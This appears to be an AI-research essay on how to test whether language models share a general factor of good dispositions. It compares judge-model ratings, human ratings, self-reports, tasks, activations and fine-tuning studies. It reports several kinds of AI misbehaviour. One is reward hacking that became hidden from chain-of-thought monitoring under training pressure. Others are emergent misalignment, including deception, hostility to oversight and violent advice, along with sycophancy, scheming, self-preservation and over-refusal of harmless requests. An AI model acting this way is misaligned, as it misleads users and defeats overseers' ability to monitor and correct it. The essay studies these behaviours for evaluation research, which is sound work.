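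Judges may also favour their own output or that of related models, and *Play Favorites* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating both biases. Suppose a judge rates 25 models on unrelated traits, and 3 of the models come from the judge's developer. If the judge adds one standard deviation to every score it gives those three, its ratings of any two traits will correlate at about .10.

Contreras avoided this problem by not letting judges rate models from their own developers, which left ten of the 25 models with two judges instead of three. This may create another bias, because judges can differ in severity. Sunkavalli found that two judges could correlate equally well with human markers yet differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in how severely they marked. If the missing judge was unusually lenient on all five dispositions, its absence would lower all five scores for those models.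 A researcher can prevent this by adjusting each judge's scores for severity before combining them.

### Human readers and users

People can rate a model after reading a few of its replies or after using it for months. Readers are like the strangers in the studies of human personality, since they see only a short piece of behaviour. Contreras had 151 such readers rate six replies each, and together they covered 300 of the models' 2,500 replies.

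Long-term users know more about a model, but they have their own biases. A model that flatters its users may strike them as kind, intelligent and honest, and many users would share this error because the model flatters all of them. Users also can't easily tell when a confident answer is false. We expect judge models to have some of the same weaknesses, because developers often train language models on human preferences.

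Human readers and judges also read the same text. If a model happens to write an unusually thoughtful reply, both will rate it highly, perhaps on several traits. In Contreras's data, human and judge scores for the 25 models correlated .58 on average when the judges scored only the 300 replies that people had read, and .51 when they scored all 2,500. The difference is small and has other possible causes, including how Contreras selected the 300 replies, but it is in the direction we would expect if chance variation in the replies they shared raised the correlation.

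### Behaviour in tasks

A task can record what a model does without relying on anyone's overall opinion of it. Han and colleagues, for example, tested sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) by giving a model a moral dilemma, telling it that the user held the opposite view, and checking whether it changed its answer. They measured one kind of honesty by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy on factual questions.

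Tasks avoid a single judge's halo effect, unless a judge model does the scoring. But a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test, and this would affect its questionnaire answers too. Success can also depend on ability as much as disposition. A more capable model may estimate the accuracy of its answers better, write code without needing shortcuts, and get higher ratings from human readers and judges. Ability could then create correlations across every method and trait, much as school marks may have done for the Italian pupils.

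Simple counts of words or phrases are also less objective than they look. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" to measure guardedness, but models that used them more often seemed less guarded to human readers (−.42). The counts apparently reflected polite deflections instead of real reluctance, and Contreras did not interpret the measure.

### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Han and colleagues mention persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to tendencies such as sycophancy. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing a model's activations when it shows the tendency with its activations when it doesn't. They can then measure how far the activations in a new conversation lie along that direction.

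This method does not depend on how a model describes itself or on how readers respond to its style, but someone has to choose and label the examples. If a judge model does so, its mistakes affect the measurement. If the honest examples are also more polite than the dishonest ones, the direction for honesty will partly measure politeness, and the two traits will seem related. Scores from different models are also hard to compare, because each model has its own activations and the same distance may not mean the same thing in both.

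### How far the methods agree

Contreras compared three of these methods on the same 25 models, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The table shows the correlations for each disposition.

| Disposition | Self-report, humans | Self-report, judges | Humans, judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
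| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Humans and judges agree with each other about as well as two people who rate the same person. The model's self-reports hardly agree with either. People's self-ratings on the Big Five, by comparison, typically correlate between .39 and .62 with ratings by those who know them well. Unreliable human ratings do not explain the difference. After correction for unreliability, the correlation between self-report and human ratings is still between −.18 and .26 for every disposition except verbosity, where it rises to .71.

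Agreement this low makes self-report almost useless as a second rater. The cross-trait cross-rater correlation is *h* = *cf*, so with same-trait agreement (*c*) of .09, even perfectly correlated traits (*f* = 1) would give an *h* of only .09. A result near zero therefore couldn't show whether there is a general factor.

Text measures that involve no rater lead to the same conclusion about self-report. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. Human ratings of verbosity correlated .44 with word count, and judges' ratings .87, so the judges were largely measuring length. However, the judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated no more than .16 with length, formatting or exclamation marks.

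The figures for responsiveness could mean that judges and self-reports share a bias. If one common quality produced all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two, .53 × .59, or about .31, but it was only .18. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between self-report and judges. Contreras suggests that both may reflect a standard, learned in training, for how a helpful assistant sounds. With only 25 models, though, the shortfall is well within sampling error, and responsiveness was the only disposition with a clear link between self-report and judges.

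Judges may also share errors. For single replies, the judges' ratings of deference correlated .32 on average, which implies a reliability of about .59 for three judges together. The human ratings of deference had a reliability of .20. If people and judges were rating the same thing, their ratings should correlate about √(.59 × .20), or .34, but they correlated .14. For guardedness, the same calculation gives .63, close to the observed .60. So the judges seem to share a standard for deference that differs from people's, while their agreement on guardedness seems to reflect the replies themselves. This comparison is rough, partly because Contreras chose the replies that people rated to cover a wide range of judge scores.

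Other studies comparing LLM judges with people find moderate agreement, though they usually cover ratings of individual texts rather than whole models. *Play Favorites* reports correlations above .40 for completeness and helpfulness, the qualities on which human raters also agreed more with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations with experts from .40 to .94 in 13 studies, with a median of .69. The lower values came mainly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on several dimensions. Rating dispositions such as kindness is probably more like rating counselling than like scoring a checklist of clinical skills.

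In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) imitated the human studies most closely. They used prompts to give 100 copies of GPT-4o different personalities, then had 15 other copies play each one's friends, relatives and coworkers. After five conversations, each observer rated the subject on the Big Five. The table shows how self-reports and the averaged observer ratings correlated with the assigned personality and with ratings by people who read the conversations.

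| Trait | Assigned, self | Assigned, observers | Humans, self | Humans, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The self-reports mostly repeated the personality given in the prompt, whether or not human readers could see it. Observers agreed with the human ratings better than the self-reports did on three of the four traits, although there were few human ratings.

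Huang and Hadfi recommend averaging five to seven observers to reduce bias. Averaging reduces errors that come from a single conversation, since each observer had a separate one, but not errors that all copies of GPT-4o make. Labelling the copies cousin or coworker does not give them different habits of judgement. For a cross-rater test, the 15 observers are therefore closer to one rater with a lot of material than to 15 raters.

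Han and colleagues compared self-report with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction human studies predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, so the mismatch between self-report and behaviour may not hold for every model.

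These results are weaker evidence about differences between models than they may seem, because Han and colleagues fitted the links within each model, across repeated runs with different prompts and settings. They tested whether a model is more sycophantic in conditions where it describes itself as more agreeable. If a model's self-description hardly varies between runs, the link will be weak even if agreeable models are more sycophantic than others. The expected direction of a link is also not always the desirable one, since agreeable people tend to conform more.

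### A case in which training separated two methods

Two methods that agree at first may stop agreeing if training directly affects one of them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published when Google released the model, gives figures for one example in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce the model's safety measures in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

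Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A small training run, which was not part of any production model, penalised reward hacking that appeared in this reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

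The model's written reasoning is a kind of self-report, and its solutions are behaviour. A researcher who used only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, but the solutions suggested the opposite. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, and openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more than that, which suggests that the wording changed even where the reasoning still revealed the hack.

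Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Training could affect other methods in the same way. If developers train a model to score well with a particular judge, that judge's ratings may improve on every trait without a matching change in behaviour.

### Which pairs researchers have compared

The table covers every pair of the five methods. Results are average correlations between models unless it states otherwise.

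| Pair | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, judges | Contreras; Huang and Hadfi | .13 between models; much higher between assigned personas |
| Self-report, humans | Contreras; Huang and Hadfi | .09 between models; −.25 to .79 between assigned personas |
| Self-report, behaviour | Han and colleagues; Contreras | Few consistent links; .12 between self-reported verbosity and word count |
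| Judges, humans | Contreras; Huang and Hadfi | .51 between models; .42 to .85 between assigned personas |
| Judges, behaviour | Contreras | Text counts only, such as .87 for verbosity and word count |
| Humans, behaviour | Contreras | Text counts only, such as .44 for verbosity and word count |
| Activations, any other method | None of the studies discussed here | – |

There is especially little evidence about real users. Huang and Hadfi cite a 2024 study by Zou and colleagues in which chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with how users perceived them. In the other studies, people read conversations they had not taken part in.

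Most of these results are about agreement on the same trait, but a test of a general factor needs correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Contreras has released all the ratings, so anyone could calculate the 20 cross-trait correlations between humans and judges. These correlations would not test a general factor of good character very well, because it is unclear whether a better model should be more or less bold, deferential, guarded or verbose.

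## Designing the test for AI dispositions

A researcher repeating the human test on language models first has to decide what the general factor would describe. It could describe how models differ along a single good-to-bad dimension, so that a model more honest than most is usually also kinder and more careful. Or it could describe how training changes a model's dispositions together, so that making one model more honest also improves its kindness and care.

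Whether models differ along one dimension and whether training one disposition changes the others are separate questions. Suppose one developer trains honesty, kindness and carefulness separately, with different data for each, and another developer neglects all three. Their models will differ along one dimension, even if training either model on honesty alone would leave its kindness unchanged. Conversely, training one disposition might change the others, but if every developer trained to the same standard, the finished models would hardly differ.

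Testing the claim about models requires many models, because each is one case, while testing the claim about training requires many versions of one model. These versions can come from separate training runs, from checkpoints (copies saved during a run) or from characters assigned in the prompt. Separate runs are the best source, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and correlations across assigned characters depend on which traits the writer combined. For example, if the writer made the honest characters kind as well, honesty and kindness will correlate.

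### Dispositions, methods and scorers

The dispositions should not be near-synonyms. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a single dominant factor in models' refusals of different kinds of harmful request. Every score in that study records whether the model refused, so the finding is about refusal rather than good character.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows how to check for this problem. It measured six traits of assigned characters by three methods and applied Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlated .73 on average, but only 68% of 360 tests met all three criteria. In two further data sets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to distinguish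 from other traits. Both belong to openness on many human inventories, so a high correlation between them would not suggest a general factor.

A better set of dispositions would be honesty when lying would be advantageous, kindness to a rude user, carefulness in a long task, and acceptance of correction. The researcher should decide which end of each scale is good before collecting data. It also helps to include a pair that might conflict, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model can do well on the first by refusing everything or on the second by refusing nothing.

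The test should use two methods with different biases. Scored tasks and judges' ratings are probably the best pair available, because self-reports agree too little with other measures. The two methods should use different conversations, so that one unusually good reply cannot raise both scores.

Each scorer should judge only one disposition and should not see the model's name or its other scores. This is easy to arrange with human scorers. If judge models do the scoring, different models, preferably from different developers, should score different dispositions, because using separate requests to the same model does not fully remove its halo effect.

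The researcher should also choose the calculation in advance, because the choice can change the result. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the same human raters had halo values of .00 to .26 when the calibration covered only humans, and .36 to .59 when it also included judge models.

### How many models

With 40 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from −.31 to .31. The table shows roughly how many independent models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between two scores.

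| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| .50 | 30 |
| .30 | 85 |
| .20 | 194 |
| .10 | 783 |

The last figure is about four times the 192 models analyzed in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which describes its analysis as the largest of its kind.

Models from one family are not independent, because they often share training data, methods and even an ancestor. Five models from one developer may therefore provide little more information than one. If each family has *g* models, and two models from the same family correlate *r*₁ on one disposition and *r*₂ on the other, the effective sample size for a correlation near zero is about

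*N* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*₁*r*₂).

Suppose the 40 models come from 8 families of 5, and family members correlate .70 on both dispositions. The effective sample is then 40 / (1 + 4 × .49), or about 13.5, and the interval around zero widens to ±.54. If family members were identical, the effective sample would be 8.

Testing each model more often makes its score more reliable but does not increase the number of models in the sample. Contreras weighted the repeated answers to each question so that each model counted once. He also repeated the factor analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. Most of the structure remained, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original was only .61, where 1 would be a perfect match.

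### An invented example

Suppose a judge model and a set of tasks each measure four dispositions in many models. The numbers in this example are invented. In each cell below, the first number applies if there is a real general factor, and the second applies if the dispositions are unrelated but the judge rates some models generously.

| Judge \ Tasks | Honesty | Kindness | Carefulness | Accepting correction |
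|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | **.52 / .49** | .31 / .03 | .27 / −.04 | .33 / .01 |
| Kindness | .28 / −.02 | **.47 / .53** | .32 / .05 | .29 / −.03 |
| Carefulness | .30 / .04 | .34 / −.05 | **.50 / .48** | .26 / .02 |
| Accepting correction | .33 / −.01 | .27 / .02 | .30 / −.02 | **.51 / .50** |

The bold cells give same-trait agreement, *c*, and the other twelve give the cross-trait correlations between methods, *h*. If both methods measure the dispositions equally well, the earlier formulas apply to the average *c* and average *h*.

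| Quantity | Real general factor | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| *w*, among the judge's own scores | .40 | .40 |
| *w*, among the task scores | .30 | .00 |
| *c* | .50 | .50 |
| *h* | .30 | .00 |
| *f* = *h*/*c* | .60 | .00 |
| Judge's contribution, *w* − *h* | .10 | .40 |

The judge's scores alone show a correlation of .40 in both worlds. With the tasks added, the estimated correlation between the dispositions themselves is .60 in one world and zero in the other.

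Averaging over twelve cells also gives a more precise estimate than a single correlation. In the generous-judge world, 40 models would give an interval of about ±.13 around the average *h* if they were independent, or about ±.22 if they had the family structure described above. Either interval is narrow enough to distinguish an average of .30 from zero. Detecting an average of .10 would require roughly 135 independent models.

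Capability could produce the same pattern of correlations as a real general factor. If capability correlated .55 with every score, it would produce correlations of .30 (.55 × .55) in all twelve cells. The researcher should therefore measure capability separately and repeat the analysis with it held constant.

### Training one disposition and measuring the others

Nobody can make forty copies of Marta, train some of them to be more honest and check whether those copies also become calmer. With a language model, this experiment is possible:

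1. Train several copies of one model on examples of honesty, several on kindness, and so on. Train further copies on similar prompts with neutral answers.
2. Repeat each kind of training with different examples and random seeds.
3. Measure every disposition by a method that played no part in the training, with scorers who do not know which copy they are scoring.
4. Subtract the average change in the neutral copies from the change in each of the others.

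If training acts on a general factor, training any one disposition should improve all the others, and training a copy of the model to be dishonest should worsen its other dispositions. The number of runs depends on money and computing power, not on how many independent models exist.

The neutral copies matter because almost any further training can change a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained some models on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions and others on the most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment (harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour), though the downvoted answers caused more. Without the highest-voted set for comparison, a researcher might have attributed all the misalignment from the downvoted set to the poor quality of its answers.

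Hunter, Terry and colleagues came closest to this design in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They tried to raise each of 24 dispositions in three models by up to four methods, including written instructions, fine-tuning (further training) on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. On average, the other 23 dispositions moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

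That ratio ignores the direction of movement, as does a similar measure for the Big Five in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026). A general factor requires the other dispositions to move toward the desirable ends of their scales, but in Hunter and colleagues' data they often did not. Fine-tuning on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by .84 standardised units and reduced agreeableness by .52. The effects were also asymmetric: training models to be honest and humble reduced narcissism by .59, but training them to be narcissistic left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−.08).

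Much of the change in dispositions did not depend on which one the fine-tuning targeted. For a given disposition, the average effect of the other fine-tuning runs predicted the effect of a new run fairly well (a rank correlation of .58). In Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, this general shift closely followed the difference between the finished model and its base version, which had not been trained as an assistant (a correlation of .88). Fine-tuning seems to have undone part of the assistant training, so the model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Two dispositions can therefore worsen together when the same training taught both and later training partly undoes it.

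Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis of 19 dispositions and found three factors that recurred in all three models. The first combines narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy, the second runs from kindness to punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. This is some evidence against a single dimension, but the analysis forced the factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not have found a general factor above them. An analysis that allowed the factors to correlate would be a fairer test.

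A single judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, produced all these scores and also supplied the reward for the reinforcement learning. When a second judge rescored 1,200 replies, the two sets of scores correlated .92. Random error is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but both judges could favour the same style. A more useful check would be to correlate one judge's honesty scores with the other's kindness scores.

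### Emergent misalignment

The best-known discovery of this kind came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

The usual way of measuring emergent misalignment cannot show whether all of a model's dispositions moved. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the procedure, in which GPT-4o scores each reply for alignment and, in a separate request, for coherence. A low alignment score could reflect cruelty, dishonesty or bad advice. The effect also varies by question. Zhang and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model's harmlessness score can range from 73 to 99 out of 100.

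Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using different questions and a different scoring guide for each. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. For the insecure code, they used secure code as the control. The table shows the average change as a share of the largest possible increase.

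| Behaviour | Bad answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | .43 | −.11 |
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | .25 | .03 |
| Discrimination | .24 | −.01 |
| Hostility to humans or human oversight | .23 | .00 |
| Abusive content | .21 | .00 |
| Dangerous content | .18 | −.02 |
| Sycophancy | .13 | .00 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | .04 | −.02 |

All eight behaviours became worse on average, and the controls hardly changed, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the change. Two of the data sets each trained a single disposition. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers raised sycophancy by .38 on average, and five other behaviours by .33. Fine-tuning on invented facts raised hallucination by .61 and five others by .31. This is much more spillover than Hunter and colleagues found, though the figures for the trained behaviours come from only 71 and 23 questions.

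These results support the claim about training, at least for bad behaviour. But the example answers may have had more than one fault. A reply that praises a reckless plan is both sycophantic and dangerous, so a model trained on it may learn both faults directly.

Domingues and colleagues also found that one component accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the changes, with positive loadings for all eight behaviours. This is weak evidence for a general factor because they had first subtracted each data set's average, which left mostly differences between the eight models in how much fine-tuning changed them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the change was .57 in Ministral-3-14B and almost zero in Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched. A model that is easily changed by fine-tuning will tend to change a lot on every behaviour,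 so the component seems to measure susceptibility to fine-tuning more than good or bad character. The effective sample size is also closer to eight, the number of models, than to 104, the number of fine-tuned versions.

Deception and help with weapons were the behaviours least related to this component. The judges also agreed least with human labels on these two, so inaccurate scoring may partly explain their apparent independence.

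Two judge models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, each scored every behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues averaged the two scores. Averaging would hide a halo that both judges share. Because the scores exist separately, anyone with the data could correlate Llama's scores for each behaviour with GPT's scores for every other behaviour, such as deception with discrimination.

A method without a judge would be better still. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the probability a model gives to a fixed bad answer and a fixed good one, before and after fine-tuning. Three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice all shifted toward the bad answers, and 27 to 35% of the replies they generated were misaligned. The fixed answers measured misalignment as a whole, but a researcher could write separate pairs for honesty, kindness and carefulness.

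### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which measure traits from a model's activations, could also serve as the second method (Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and showed that the vectors predict how fine-tuning changes a model's personality. Adding a vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

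If movement along the sycophancy vector predicts sycophantic replies, two methods agree about one trait. To test for a general factor, we need to know whether that movement also predicts invented facts, and whether the link is stronger than neutral fine-tuning would produce. Three undesirable traits are a narrow set, so a good test would add carefulness or acceptance of correction. If the same judge model selects the examples behind the vectors and scores the replies, its bias can affect both methods.

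Similar directions in the activations are weak evidence on their own. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24 traits, one at a time, and compared the average changes in its activations. In all 276 pairs, the two changes pointed in broadly the same direction, even for traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. About half of each change was a shift common to all the fine-tuned versions. After the researchers removed this shift, the supposed opposites were no more opposed than random pairs. A researcher who had trained the model only on bad traits might have mistaken the common shift for a dimension of bad character.

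### Factor analyses across models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a general factor across models. It tested 24 models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios, covering honesty, safety, manipulation, resistance to attacks, acceptance of oversight and scheming. The behaviours correlated .54 on average, and one component explained 60% of the variance. Only self-preservation had a negative loading on it, and that loading was close to zero (−.11).

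However, one judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored everything, so .54 is a within-rater correlation. The judge's scores correlated .84 with people's average scores on 50 scenarios, so they were not arbitrary. But the judge and the people rarely identified the same faults, even when they gave similar scores. This could happen if the scores reflected an overall impression, or if the faults were not clearly defined.

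The general factor also correlated .72 with a measure of capability in the 19 models that had one. If a single factor explains the correlations between behaviours, a typical behaviour loads about .73 on it and so correlates about .53 with capability. Holding capability constant would then reduce the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36. Capability therefore seems to explain only part of the factor. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the rest may reflect developers who train many good behaviours at once. The 24 models come from only nine developers, so the effective sample is small.

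Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a different result with several scorers. They analysed 134 models on eight safety tests, each with its own prescribed scoring method, such as a judge model, a trained classifier or a search for certain phrases. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%, and the factors for strict refusal and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (.01). Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were worse at answering harmless ones (correlations of −.67 to −.77), whereas a general factor of good behaviour should improve both.

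This is the best evidence against a single dimension across models, but each test uses only one scoring method, so differences between methods can look like differences between dispositions. For example, the third factor joins the only two tests scored by searching for phrases, so it may partly reflect that method. The trade-off between the two kinds of refusal is more convincing, because the tests that show it include one of each kind scored by judge models.

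The two studies also used different tests, so we cannot attribute the disagreement to the number of scorers alone. Petrova and Burden have released their scenarios and scores. Other judges could rescore the replies, with a different judge for each group of behaviours. The change in the average correlation would show how much of the .54 depends on using one judge.

Other analyses find several dimensions, but many of them concern style. In Contreras's self-report data, responsiveness came closest to a general factor. He describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor, and it drew on 11 of the 12 areas his questions covered. But guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four factors. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found six factors in records of models carrying out tasks, such as how much a model analyses before it acts. For most of these factors, neither end is obviously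 better, so they have little bearing on either claim.

### Which results would count

The table assumes that the dispositions are distinct and that their good ends were fixed in advance.

| Result | Models differ along one dimension | Training moves dispositions together |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of dispositions correlates clearly across methods, with capability held constant and families allowed for | For | Neither |
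| One judge's scores correlate, but the cross-method correlations are near zero, although the methods agree well on each disposition | Against | Neither |
| The cross-method correlations are near zero, and the methods barely agree on any disposition | Neither | Neither |
| Models that do better on some dispositions consistently do worse on others | Against | Neither |
| Training any one disposition improves all the others more than neutral training does, as measured by a separate method | Neither | For |
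| Training one disposition improves some of the others and worsens the rest | Neither | Against |
| Neutral training changes the dispositions as much as targeted training does | Neither | Neither |
| The untrained dispositions improve in the training judge's scores, but not in tasks that do detect the trained one | Neither | Against |
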